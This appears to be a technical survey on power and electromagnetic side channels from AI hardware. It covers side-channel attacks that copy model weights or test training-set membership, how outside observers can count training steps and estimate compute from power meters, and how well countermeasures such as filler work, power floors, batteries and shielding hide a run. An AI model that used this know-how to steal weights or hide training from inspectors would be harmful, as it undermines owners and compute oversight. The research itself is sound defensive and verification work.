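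The choice of inputs can decide whether an attack works. In deep layers, real photographs gave much better results than random pixels. For each weight, Qaiss and colleagues also chose the position of the convolutional filter where the input varied most. With 40,000 traces, this produced a copy of VGG-11 that was as accurate as the original, while an attack that always used the same position failed.

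These findings cast doubt on tests that use networks with random weights, as BarraCUDA did. In the simulations, such networks behaved differently from trained ones. Depending on how Qaiss and colleagues chose the random weights, the values in deeper layers either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards.

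### An approximate copy is enough for a thief

Even 150,000 noise-free traces did not produce an exact copy of the eight-layer network, but 5,000 were enough to produce an equally accurate one. Rounding can hide a small error in a weight from the attacker, but the same rounding often removes the error's effect on the network's output. ReLU also removes errors that change one negative value into another, since it turns both into zero.

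More seriously, the attack sometimes recovered the last layer's weights for one category with their signs reversed, and the copy then consistently misclassified pictures of that category. This can happen because reversing the sign of every weight in a sum hardly changes the pattern of bit flips if all the inputs to the layer are zero or positive. A thief can find and fix the error with a few labelled examples.

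Even a partial copy has some value. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to nearly match the original's accuracy.

### What realistic noise does

For the eight-layer network, noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised the number of traces needed from 5,000 to about 200,000. With a standard deviation of 16 bits, even 800,000 traces were not enough.

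Real measurements can be far noisier than that. Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it matched BarraCUDA's results, which required noise with a standard deviation of 850 bits, although the signal ranges only from 0 to 16 bits. They then simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained image classifier and recovered 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer and 1.7 percent in the second.

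In a reproduction of BarraCUDA's own setting, the figures were 86 and 76 percent. That network had random weights, and the attack used the true values of all earlier weights at every step, so errors could not build up. A real attacker would not have those values. The BarraCUDA results therefore show that weights leak from these chips, but not that anyone could copy a whole trained model this way.

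The noise estimate may overstate the difficulty of newer attacks, since Kraken's better predictions greatly reduced the number of traces needed. Models that use whole numbers could also be easier to copy, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Qaiss and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### Would it work during training?

All of these attacks targeted inference, so what follows about training is reasoning rather than a test result. The obvious difficulty is that correlation power analysis combines many traces of the same secret, while the optimiser changes the weights after every step. Batina and colleagues describe the same problem for secret inputs, where an attacker cannot combine measurements if the input changes between them.

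Each weight is used many times within a step, which makes the problem less severe. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, each step processes 4 million tokens, and every token normally passes through every matrix. The 100,000 traces in Kraken, with 16 simultaneous multiplications each, amount to 1.6 million uses of a weight, fewer than in a single training step. But the cluster divides this work among copies of the model. If there are 100 copies, each processes 40,000 tokens per step, and an attacker would need probes on 40 of them to observe 1.6 million uses. Data-centre GPUs are also much larger than the chip in Kraken and would probably add more noise.

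Some weights also change slowly. Training software often keeps a precise copy of each weight for the optimiser and a rounded 16-bit copy for the matrix multiplications. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the values just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. If each step moves the precise weight by 0.00001 in the same direction, the rounded copy changes only about once every 390 steps. But for a weight near 0.01, the rounded copy changes about every six steps, and such small weights are common in language models.

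The inputs are a bigger obstacle. The attacker must know them to predict any bit flips, but an outsider does not choose the training examples or know which ones are in each batch. For deeper layers, the attacker would also need the current weights of all the earlier layers. Someone who knew the starting weights, the training settings and the exact order of the data could largely repeat the run without any sensor, using as much computation as the original.

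Weights are usually much easier to steal from a finished model on a device the attacker has than from a training cluster. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone with access to the model can submit inputs and record as many traces as they like.

### Reading the data itself

An attacker who knows the weights can reverse the method to look for the input. Batina and colleagues did this on a microcontroller with a single trace. The first layer multiplies each input by many known weights in turn, so one trace contains many measurements of that input. About 20 multiplications were enough to recover an input reliably. Mohammadi and colleagues describe several attacks that reconstruct pictures from the power draw of reprogrammable chips during inference.

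Applying this to training is circular, because the observer needs the current weights to recover the training examples and the examples to recover the weights. An insider who already had one could in principle try to recover the other.

### Testing whether an example was in the training set

Membership inference has the more modest goal of finding out whether developers trained a model on an example the attacker already has, such as a patient's record. This can work because models often make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on than on new ones. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tested whether this difference shows up in power draw.

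Researchers ran small image classifiers on two microcontrollers and measured the power drawn during inference. They also trained four substitute models on similar pictures and ran them on the same kind of chip. Because they knew which pictures each substitute had been trained on, they could train software to distinguish the power traces of those pictures from the traces of new ones. The difference was clearest at the end of the calculation, when the chip picks the category with the highest score.

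Sanjaya and Mishra measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training picture scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.907, but the model in that test had largely memorised its training pictures. It classified 93.9 percent of them correctly and only 19 percent of new ones, so the attack could do well partly by detecting whether the model was right. When they used only correctly classified pictures, the AUC fell to 0.685.

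Models that had memorised less also leaked less. The table shows results for a classifier of handwritten digits on one of the microcontrollers:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 70.4% | 0.794 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 0.670 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 94.9% | 0.568 |

An average also doesn't show how rarely an attacker can be confident about a single picture. If the attacker tolerates wrongly flagging 1 percent of new pictures as training pictures, the attack on the model with the AUC of 0.907 identified about 20 percent of the training pictures. For the digit classifier with 2,000 training pictures, it identified 1.4 percent, hardly better than the 1 percent expected by chance.

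The attacker needs physical access to the device, a matching device to practise on, knowledge of the architecture, similar data and the correct label of the picture being tested. The attack targets a finished model, so it does not show what a power trace recorded during training would reveal. Large language models would probably be harder targets, because developers train them on far more data and often use most of it only once or a few times, which leaves less memorisation to detect.

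## Can an observer follow a run's progress and estimate its compute?

An observer with a suitable power meter can count a run's training steps. Total compute is harder to estimate, but an estimate within a factor of two or three is realistic if the operator is honest about the hardware and software. Engineers track how well the model is learning through the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. No published study appears to have recovered the loss from power draw.

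### Counting steps

The number of completed steps is the cadence added up over time:

N = ∫ f(t) dt

A run with a steady cadence of 0.9 hertz completes 77,760 steps a day. Because the cadence drifts, the observer has to keep tracking it. The line tracker that Kimpson and colleagues use for detection sorts frequencies into bins 0.0625 hertz wide, so its estimate of a steady cadence could be off by up to 0.031 hertz, or 2,700 steps a day. A longer recording of a steady stretch would reduce this error.

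Counting steps requires a faster meter than detecting a run. With two readings a second, the tracker can still detect a run with a cadence of 1.3 hertz, but it would count 60,480 steps a day instead of 112,320 because of aliasing.

The clearest line in the spectrum may not mark whole steps either. The fine-tuning recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace* have a nested pattern, with several forward and backward passes on small batches before each optimiser update. If a run makes eight such passes per step and the observer counts each one as a step, they will count 77,760 steps a day when the run completes 9,720.

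Steps in the largest runs can also take much longer than a second. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta in which a normal step took about 20 seconds. That is 0.05 hertz, or 4,320 steps a day, far below the tracker's search range. But such slow steps are easier to record, and even grid control-room equipment that takes one reading every five seconds could follow them.

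Some of the steps an observer counts will be repeats, because a conventional run returns to its last checkpoint after a hardware failure and redoes the steps since then. If it saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and fails at a random moment, it repeats about 50 steps on average.

### From steps to tokens

The observer must know the batch size to convert steps into tokens. At 77,760 steps a day, a run processes 311 billion tokens a day if each step uses 4 million tokens, and 1.24 trillion if each step uses 16 million.

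The batch size can also change during a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of an earlier generation of models, gives the schedule for a model with 405 billion parameters. The batch size began at 4 million tokens per step, doubled to 8 million after 252 million tokens of training, and doubled again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. The first setting lasted only 63 steps and the second about 359,000. An observer who assumed 8 million throughout would undercount the tokens in every step after the second doubling by half.

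The second doubling might have been visible from outside. If 16,000 GPUs each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the computing in each step would have taken about 3 seconds before the change and 6 after. An observer who saw steps occur half as often at the same average power could reasonably conclude that each step now contained twice as much work. A slower network would also lengthen the steps, but average power would fall because the chips would spend more time waiting.

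None of this shows how much of the run remains. Meta planned for the learning rate to fall over 1.2 million steps, and later trained the model on longer texts in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens. The arithmetic in attention layers grows with the square of the text length, so these stages could shift the cadence again. An observer who knew the company's usual recipe might recognise such a shift as a sign that the run was nearly over. An observer without that knowledge may be unable to tell a run that is 40 percent complete from one that is 80 percent complete.

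### Starts, stops and interruptions

Several events in a run last long enough for even a slow meter to detect. According to the Llama 3 report, a data centre's power draw can change instantly by tens of megawatts when a job starts or ends, or when all its GPUs wait for a checkpoint.

| Event | Likely effect on power | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Two plateaus while the software loads, then the training pattern | Plateaus seen in fine-tuning on four GPUs |
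| Checkpoint | Dips at regular intervals | No dip if saving happens in the background |
| Failure and restart | A drop lasting minutes, then another start-up | Planned maintenance looks similar |
| Evaluation | A change in level during each test | Tests may run on other machines |
| End | A lasting drop | Looks like a failure at first |

*LLM-PowerTrace* reports that computing largely pauses while the software saves a checkpoint, and power falls close to the level of a GPU that is active but doing little. *EasyRider* describes a test on two directly connected GPUs in which checkpoints caused the only dips. An observer who knows how many steps separate two checkpoints can use these dips as a second way to count steps. Meta's large run normally saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

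Other systems save checkpoints without pausing training. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes one that copies the model's state to ordinary memory and writes it to storage in the background, typically every five minutes, without affecting training. A run may therefore be saving checkpoints even if its trace has no checkpoint dips.

The length of a checkpoint pause is also a poor guide to model size, because it depends on the storage system. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that in a training run on 504 GPUs, saving checkpoints used only 16 percent of the storage system's maximum write speed on average. Loading a checkpoint after a restart used 21.5 percent of the maximum read speed.

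Failures are frequent in large runs. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours, and 47 of those interruptions were planned. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If all the GPUs had to restart together, recovery would take up to 10 of those 18 minutes, leaving as little as 44 percent of the time for training.

Salpekar and colleagues' alternative divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model, and restarts only the group that failed. This shortens the stall to 3 minutes and raises the training share to 80 percent. Power should then drop briefly across the whole cluster and mostly return while the failed group, 5 to 10 percent of the GPUs, is still restarting. They did not publish power measurements that could confirm this.

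The failure rate per server varies too much for an observer to estimate a cluster's size from how often it fails. With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had 4.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. A later Meta job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3, and the figure for 100,000 GPUs works out at 6.4.

Evaluation is the least certain of these events to show up in a run's power draw. If the run pauses for a test, its power draw will probably change until the test ends. But a company can instead test a copied checkpoint on separate machines without pausing the run.

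### Estimating operations from energy

To estimate total computing, an observer doesn't need to see individual steps. Average power and duration are enough, together with an assumption about how many operations the site performs per joule. Suppose a site draws 80 megawatts for 60 days:

E = 80 × 10⁶ watts × 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴ joules

At an assumed 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the total is

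C = 4.1 × 10¹⁴ × 2.9 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is slightly above the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. The assumed efficiency is equivalent to each chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second while the site draws about 1,380 watts per chip, including server, network and cooling power. Latif and colleagues measured an H100 server that drew about 990 watts per GPU while training a language model, not counting the building's cooling.

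Other plausible assumptions put the same energy on either side of the threshold:

| Hardware and use | Operations per second per chip | Site power per chip | Operations per joule | Total in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as above | 400 trillion | 1,380 W | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, poorly used | 200 trillion | 1,150 W | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| A100 | 150 trillion | 650 W | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
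| B300 with 8-bit numbers | 858 trillion | 2,000 W | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

The B300's speed comes from Tao and colleagues, who achieved it on up to 512 GPUs with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. The other speeds and all the power figures are illustrative.

Interruptions add to the error. Suppose a cluster trains for 8 minutes out of every 18 and draws 40 percent of its normal power for the rest. Only two thirds of its energy goes into training, so an observer who ignored the stalls would overestimate the run's compute by 50 percent. Power readings taken every minute would be enough for the observer to find such stalls and exclude them.

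The observer also has to decide which operations to count. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about a third more operations than the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. This extra arithmetic adds to the energy used but doesn't train the model on any more data.

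### How closely power follows useful work

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, studied how power relates to utilisation on six types of GPU. They measured almost 3,000 training runs, each on a single GPU. By utilisation they mean the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second

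Power rose roughly linearly with utilisation on every GPU, but the slope varied. Each additional percentage point of utilisation added 4.49 watts on an A100 and 1.21 watts on AMD's MI210. Predictions from one line per GPU were typically off by about 10 percent, and using a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1 percent.

Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from utilisation, but an observer has to do the reverse, which magnifies the error. If an A100 draws 300 watts, a 10 percent error is 30 watts, equivalent to almost 7 percentage points of utilisation. For a chip at 40 percent utilisation, the compute estimate would then be off by about 17 percent. With a 1 percent error in power, it would be off by less than 2 percent. Knowing the number format and batch size therefore helps the observer a lot.

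On some chips, power draw reveals very little. NVIDIA's small L4 card idled at 64 watts and drew only about 10 watts more when training. Because its power hardly changed, it was easy to predict, but an observer could learn little from it about utilisation.

The straight line also fails when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. With a batch size of one, utilisation fell below 1.3 percent while power stayed at about 60 percent of its level with a batch of 128. Small batches can also raise total energy, as when Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice. Both runs performed about the same arithmetic, but the one with small batches used four times as much energy. The server's idle draw of 1.86 kilowatts explains only part of the gap. Without it, the small-batch run still used about 73 kilowatt-hours and the other about 20.

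### Why a power meter cannot fix the number of operations

Even a perfect meter measures only P in the equation P = rF + P₀. The energy per operation, r, and the power not used for arithmetic, P₀, remain unknown.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy an A100 used per operation when multiplying matrices, across 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers with the most demanding values. One joule could therefore power between about 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations.

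The number format caused most of this variation, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. Data values changed it by a factor of 1.88 and data location by 1.04. The location effect was probably small because these calculations used each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the chip's clock speed and voltage, but they estimate these would add another factor of about 1.5.

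Knowing the number format removes most of the uncertainty. For 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, the range was only 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. P₀ also varied. With no work running, the card drew 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had been doing before.

### The bound on undeclared computing

Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to ask how much undeclared computing an inspector could rule out. They assume that the inspector has a trustworthy meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran. They express the answer, β, as a share of the operations the chip could perform during the whole period in the declared number format:

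β = min [ h(r_high − r_low)/r_min + ΔP₀/(r_min · F_max), (1 − h)γ ]

The declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, and its energy per operation lies between r_low and r_high. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the power not used for arithmetic, F_max is the chip's peak speed in the declared number format, and r_min is the least energy an undeclared operation could need. γ is the chip's peak speed in its fastest relevant format divided by F_max. On an A100, γ is 2 when the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, because the chip can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

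The first expression in the brackets is a limit set by energy. It divides the energy the inspector cannot account for by the least energy an operation can use. The second is a limit set by time, since the chip cannot do other work while it is busy with the declared work. If the declared work fills 90 percent of the chip's capacity, the energy limit is about 2.2 and the time limit is 0.2, so β is 0.2.

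An inspector who wants a guarantee has to use the least favourable value of h. This gives a bound of 1.16, meaning the inspector cannot use the power trace to rule out undeclared work of up to 116 percent of what the chip could do in the declared format. This upper limit is cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty works against the inspector at once. However, Kimpson and colleagues showed in a test on an A100 that an ambiguity of at least 0.41 is physically possible, so the ambiguity does not come only from cautious assumptions.

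More information lowers the bound:

| What the inspector knows or assumes, added row by row | Bound |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as two measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The card's idle power is that of a card already in use | 0.059 |

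The lower values are much harder to justify than the first. To obtain 0.34, the inspector must know the clock speed at which the declared work ran, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing it is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the inspector can rerun the work and the bound will still be near 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the inspector's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. A difference of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54. Lowering the bound to 0.071 requires an assumption about what the undeclared work is, which the inspector cannot check with any meter.

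If these results applied to a whole facility that could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, a bound of 1.16 would leave room for 3.5 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations, well above the former US threshold. A bound of 0.059 would leave room for 1.8 × 10²⁵. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only one GPU model and used its built-in energy counter. They don't extend the bound to many chips behind one meter, where power conversion and cooling would add uncertainty.

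Their calculation uses only total energy. They suggest that the shape of the trace, or a second signal such as an electromagnetic measurement of the clock, could narrow the bound, but they have not tested either.

### Does power reveal the loss?

Power should have little connection to loss, because the amount of arithmetic in a step depends on the size of the model and the batch, not on whether the predictions are right. A run that has stopped improving still performs the same matrix multiplications. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) relates GPU power to the number of samples and passes that each GPU processes per hour, both of which measure speed rather than learning.

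Power could still be weakly connected to a run's progress, because it also depends on the data being processed, and training changes the weights and the values that pass through the network. However, the experiments on this effect compared artificial matrices rather than stages of a training run. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, power rose quickly once more than about 6 percent of a matrix was random, and processing some half-random matrices took as much power as processing fully random ones. If processing real weights already takes close to that much power, further changes during training may barely affect it.

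Timing results support the same conclusion. When Tao and colleagues replaced one kind of random weights with another on a B300, the time for a large matrix operation changed by only 2 percent, compared with 39 percent when they used zeros. Each result comes from only five timed repetitions. A 2 percent change in a real run would also be hard to attribute to learning, since daily temperature changes can affect speed nearly as much.

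Interruptions are also a poor guide to a run's progress. Engineers may stop a run and return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss suddenly rises, but from outside this looks like recovery from a hardware failure. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, only 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions came from numerical errors or corrupted data. The Llama 3 team reports few sudden rises in loss and no need to intervene.

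An observer could instead estimate the run's total compute and look up the loss that well-designed models usually reach with that much. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even an estimate that is off by a factor of two might give a fairly good prediction. But the prediction would be for a typical run, so it would not show whether this run had poor data, a badly chosen learning rate or a fault that stopped the model from learning.

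## Which countermeasures work, and what do they cost?

No single measure hides a training run from every sensor. Restricting access to software power readings adds very little overhead, but it doesn't stop a physical probe. Power smoothing weakens the regular power swings that a facility meter records, but it requires extra energy or new hardware and leaves much of the signal near the chips intact. Masking could protect weights even from a probe, but it would at least double the arithmetic.

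### Restricting software power readings

The simplest defence is to stop untrusted programs from reading a chip's power sensor. The tests with Docker containers and a divided A100 showed that Linux's restrictions and NVIDIA's recommendation to disable the readings left gaps.

In *Dissecting the Origins of the Power Side-Channel in Deep Neural Networks*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) recommend blocking the nvidia-smi tool in the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among cloud customers. They consider this less practical on desktop computers, which their users usually control. The block also has to cover NVML, the library nvidia-smi uses, because other programs can call it directly.

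A provider could instead make the readings coarser. One-minute averages remove nearly all trace of the training steps but still show when a job starts and stops. One reading a second is still too fine, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training at that rate. The classifier also used memory, clock speed and utilisation, so hiding only the power readings would leave much of the data it relied on.

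Timing can partly replace a power reading. Oracle tracks how busy a GPU is by repeatedly starting a tiny program on it and measuring how long the program takes. The program takes longer on a busy GPU because it has to wait. The measurement responds to a change in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle developed this for power smoothing on its own machines, but a spy who could run programs on the same GPU might use it to follow training steps without power readings. Dividing the GPU into slices should make this harder, because the spy's program and the training run would then share fewer parts of the chip.

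Restricting access to power readings has little downside as long as the operator can still see them, since it needs them to manage power. Customers do lose an easy way to measure their energy use.

### Why power smoothing is not designed for secrecy

Companies smooth the power draw of training runs to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues were concerned that regular swings in power could resonate with generator shafts and long transmission lines and damage equipment. A utility may therefore limit how quickly a site's power changes, how far it varies over short periods, and how strongly it oscillates in a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 hertz.

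A site can meet these limits and still reveal the rate of its training steps. The limits apply to the size of a power swing, but a detector compares the swing's peak in the spectrum with the surrounding noise. A swing too small to harm a generator can therefore be easy to detect when the noise is low.

### Filling the pauses with extra work

A second program can keep a GPU busy with pointless matrix multiplications whenever training pauses. Choukse and colleagues built such a program, Firefly, that slows training by less than 5 percent, though this could still lengthen a 60-day run by up to three days. Firefly also uses processor cores to check the GPU's activity every millisecond, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training job.

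Firefly has to stop periodically to check whether training has resumed, but Oracle's timing method avoids these stops. Oracle reports minimal slowdown but gives no figure, and its published demonstration uses a synthetic workload.

The energy cost depends on how deep the pauses are. If power is high for a fraction r of each step and falls by a fraction δ for the rest, filling the pauses completely raises energy use by

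(1 − r)δ / [1 − (1 − r)δ]

With r = 0.7, a 30 percent drop raises energy use by 10 percent and an 80 percent drop raises it by 32 percent. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that GPU energy would rise by about 11 percent for the Llama-2 fine-tuning job that Vercellino and colleagues recorded. The increase at the electricity meter would be only about 4 percent, because other server parts and cooling also use power.

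Some of the signal survives because the filler takes time to react. Each step still contains a short dip of d seconds, where d is the reaction time. If a step lasts T seconds, the share of the main spectral line's amplitude that remains is

sin(πd/T) / sin(πr)

The table compares Parshall's job, which has 10.2-second steps, with a run that has 1-second steps and r = 0.7:

| Reaction time | Share left, 10.2-second steps | Share left, 1-second steps |
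|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 25 ms | 0.8% | 9.7% |
| 100 ms | 3.1% | 38% |

Filler is therefore most effective on runs with long steps. These results are calculated, and Parshall notes that nobody has yet measured how much signal remains when filler is used at a real installation.

Filler hides much less from measurements taken near the chip. It runs only while training leaves the GPU idle, so the detailed pattern of the forward and backward passes should stay largely unchanged. A fast filler might hide the dip during the optimiser update that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector relies on, but its own matrix multiplications could produce a recognisable pattern instead. No published work has tested either effect.

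### Power floors and ramp limits on the chip

NVIDIA's GB200 has a built-in power-smoothing feature. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra power whenever the workload would draw less. The operator also sets how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip stays at the minimum after work stops. The chip's own power controller does the smoothing, so the feature can respond very quickly and needs no second program.

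The minimum can be at most 90 percent of the chip's rated power, while brief peaks can reach 110 percent. A chip rated at 1,000 watts could therefore still vary between 900 and 1,100 watts. If 10,000 such chips changed together, their total power would swing by up to 2 megawatts. Parshall expects a swing of about half that in one-second averages, because the peaks are short. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job whose power must stay within a 10-megawatt range, which this feature cannot achieve alone.

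In Choukse and colleagues' simulation of a real training trace, a 90 percent power floor raised energy use by 10.5 percent. For a 100-megawatt job, the extra energy would cost about $9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The smoothing feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle puts the service life of the smoothing built into newer NVIDIA racks at one to two years, depending on use. An operator who relied on it for secrecy throughout a long series of runs might have to replace hardware early.

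Kimpson and colleagues simulated two similar changes to the shape of a run's power draw. One raised power in the low phase of each step towards the level of the high phase, as a power floor does. The other replaced sudden changes with ramps lasting 0.1 to 1 second, which remove the higher multiples of the cadence but leave the line at the cadence itself. The study's line tracker still detected every run at every setting of both changes.

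The result for raising the low phase may overstate how visible a smoothed run is, because the tracker may sometimes have followed a small background job instead of the main run. The background jobs in the simulated facility kept their usual rhythm, and flattening the main run left less noise to mask them.

### Batteries and capacitors

Energy storage can smooth the power draw without pointless arithmetic. It charges when the chips draw little and discharges when they draw a lot. The energy it must move in each step is

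E = ΔP · r(1 − r) · T

For a 2-megawatt swing at 0.9 hertz with r = 0.7, the energy to be stored is about 470 kilojoules, or 0.13 kilowatt-hours. Storing that much energy is easy, but handling the power is harder because the equipment has to absorb 1.4 megawatts in the low phase and switch between charging and discharging twice in every step.

*EasyRider* presents a prototype from Stanford University that places a battery beside each rack. The battery supplies or absorbs the difference between the current the rack needs, i_R, and the current it takes from the building, i_G. Its control rule amounts to

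di_G/dt = β(i_R − i_G)

The prototype sets β to 0.1 per second, so the building's current moves gradually towards the rack's. This is a low-pass filter like the one that describes heat, with a cutoff frequency of β/2π, or 0.016 hertz. A separate circuit of coils and capacitors removes fluctuations above about 4 hertz. The battery's formula gives these values:

| Training steps | Share of the swing that survives |
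|---|---|
| One every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz) | 30% |
| One every 5 seconds (0.2 Hz) | 8% |
| 0.9 per second (0.9 Hz) | 1.8% |

A run with 20-second steps, like Meta's, would therefore keep almost a third of its power swing. A smaller β would hide the swing better but require a larger battery.

The 10-kilowatt prototype cost about $3,500 in parts, or 35 cents per watt, so equipping a 100-megawatt cluster at that price would cost $35 million. *EasyRider* estimates that equipping a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25 percent of the rack's price, and says mass production should lower the cost. In a test with two old GPUs, the prototype used 19 percent less energy than filler work. Modeling suggests the battery would last about 10 to 60 years, depending on the size and frequency of the power swings.

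NVIDIA has put smaller energy stores into the power supplies of its GB300 racks. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, each supply contains capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. That covers a 1,000-watt drop for 65 milliseconds, so longer pauses also require a power floor. In NVIDIA's charts of racks running the same workload with and without storage, storage made the current from the building much smoother and lowered its average peak by 30 percent, but the current to the chips had the same spikes.

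All storage has the same limitation, because it smooths only the power upstream of it. A battery at the facility's grid connection does not smooth the swings in any hall, row or rack. A rack battery smooths the power at a neighbour's socket and at the facility meter, but not in an individual card's supply cable. Kimpson and colleagues add that a meter on the battery itself would record the cadence of the training steps, since the battery has to charge and discharge in each one.

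Storage also leaves the run's total energy use, start and end visible. To hide them, the storage would have to power the cluster for the whole run.

### How small a swing an observer can still detect

Tests using recordings from real power lines give a rough idea of how much smoothing an operator needs. Parshall added recordings of training jobs to recordings from lines serving the California Institute of Technology and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A detector then searched each hour of data, mostly at one reading a second, for a regular pulse.

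The training pulse was hard to find when the load was spread evenly over the three phases of the supply, as it usually is in a large data centre. A fine-tuning job then needed a swing of about 0.4 to 1.6 percent of the line's load to be detected in 80 percent of hours. When the load was on a single phase, a swing of about 0.5 kilowatts was enough on a 724-kilovolt-ampere line, or less than 0.1 percent, because comparing the phases cancels the variation they share and leaves the training pulse.

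In the earlier example, the power draw of 10,000 synchronised chips swung by 2 megawatts, or 33 percent of the average load. A battery like *EasyRider*'s would reduce this swing to about 0.6 percent at 0.9 hertz, close to the limit for a balanced load. With a 90 percent power floor, the remaining swing could be 10 to 20 percent, far above that limit.

This comparison probably favours the operator. The tests used campus power lines, where ordinary equipment causes a lot of background variation, and pulses that repeated only about every 10 seconds. A dedicated AI site may have less background variation. A rack battery also smooths the random fluctuations of the servers behind it, so the periodic power swing from training may still stand out against them. The swing becomes harder to detect only when what remains of it is small compared with noise from the meter or from equipment the battery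 doesn't serve, such as cooling. An observer can also combine many hours of data.

### Shielding, distance and filtered supplies

Smoothing power draw does little against an antenna, because the radio emissions depend on memory traffic as well as power. Distance weakens the emissions, but a better antenna can make up for it. Xiao and colleagues' ModelSpy attack mostly worked within about six metres, but in a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna they recorded usable signals from more than 10 metres away. Ordinary walls offered little protection.

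A continuous metal enclosure should work much better at radio frequencies. A field entering metal weakens to 37 percent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (πfμ))

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. For aluminium, the skin depth is about a thousandth of a millimetre at 5 gigahertz, so even thin sheet metal is enough. The weak points are the openings for air and cables. The wavelength at 5 gigahertz is 6 centimetres, and a slot half that long can let a lot of the signal out.

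Slowly changing magnetic fields around a supply cable are much harder to block. At 200 hertz, where Gargiulo and Kulp found the clearest differences between the phases of training, the skin depth of aluminium (the depth at which a field falls to about 37% of its surface strength) is about 6 millimetres. Running the outgoing and return wires close together helps more than shielding, because their fields then cancel. Neither measure stops someone who can open the server and clamp a probe around one wire.

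Xiao and colleagues propose radio jamming instead of shielding. In their tests, a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer lowered the accuracy of layer labels from 97.1 to 88.4 percent and of hyperparameters from 88.4 to 80.7 percent, but the effect was small at two metres. A jammer would have to be stronger and cover the whole 5 to 6 gigahertz range, which would also disrupt Wi-Fi.

A filter between a server's power supply and the shared line can block the high-frequency ripple that Islam and Ren used to track neighbouring tenants. It has to sit there because the power supply itself produces the ripple. A coil and capacitor with a cutoff of 5 kilohertz would let through about 0.6 percent of a ripple at 66 kilohertz. This filter would not smooth the power swings caused by training steps near 1 hertz. Smoothing those requires a battery or a very large filter.

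### Adding noise to the computation

An operator can also run unrelated work to make a model's signal harder to interpret. Arefin and Serwadda ran random matrix multiplications alongside image classifiers on an RTX 2060 Super. Without the multiplications, their attack identified the type of classifier about 73 percent of the time, against 9 percent for random guessing. They used increasingly large matrices to bring its accuracy closer to 9 percent, and measured the effect on power use. An attacker who trained on equally noisy recordings might do better.

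Xiao and colleagues suggest a similar defence, running dummy models alongside the real one, but warn that it can slow inference significantly. On a training cluster, dummy models would take computing capacity away from the real run.

Noise is a weak defence against an attacker who can average many recordings, or traces. If it doubles the standard deviation of the measured signal without changing the part that depends on the weights, the attacker needs about four times as many traces. Improved attacks can more than offset this increase. Kraken needed about 100,000 traces on average, whereas the earlier BarraCUDA attack needed millions.

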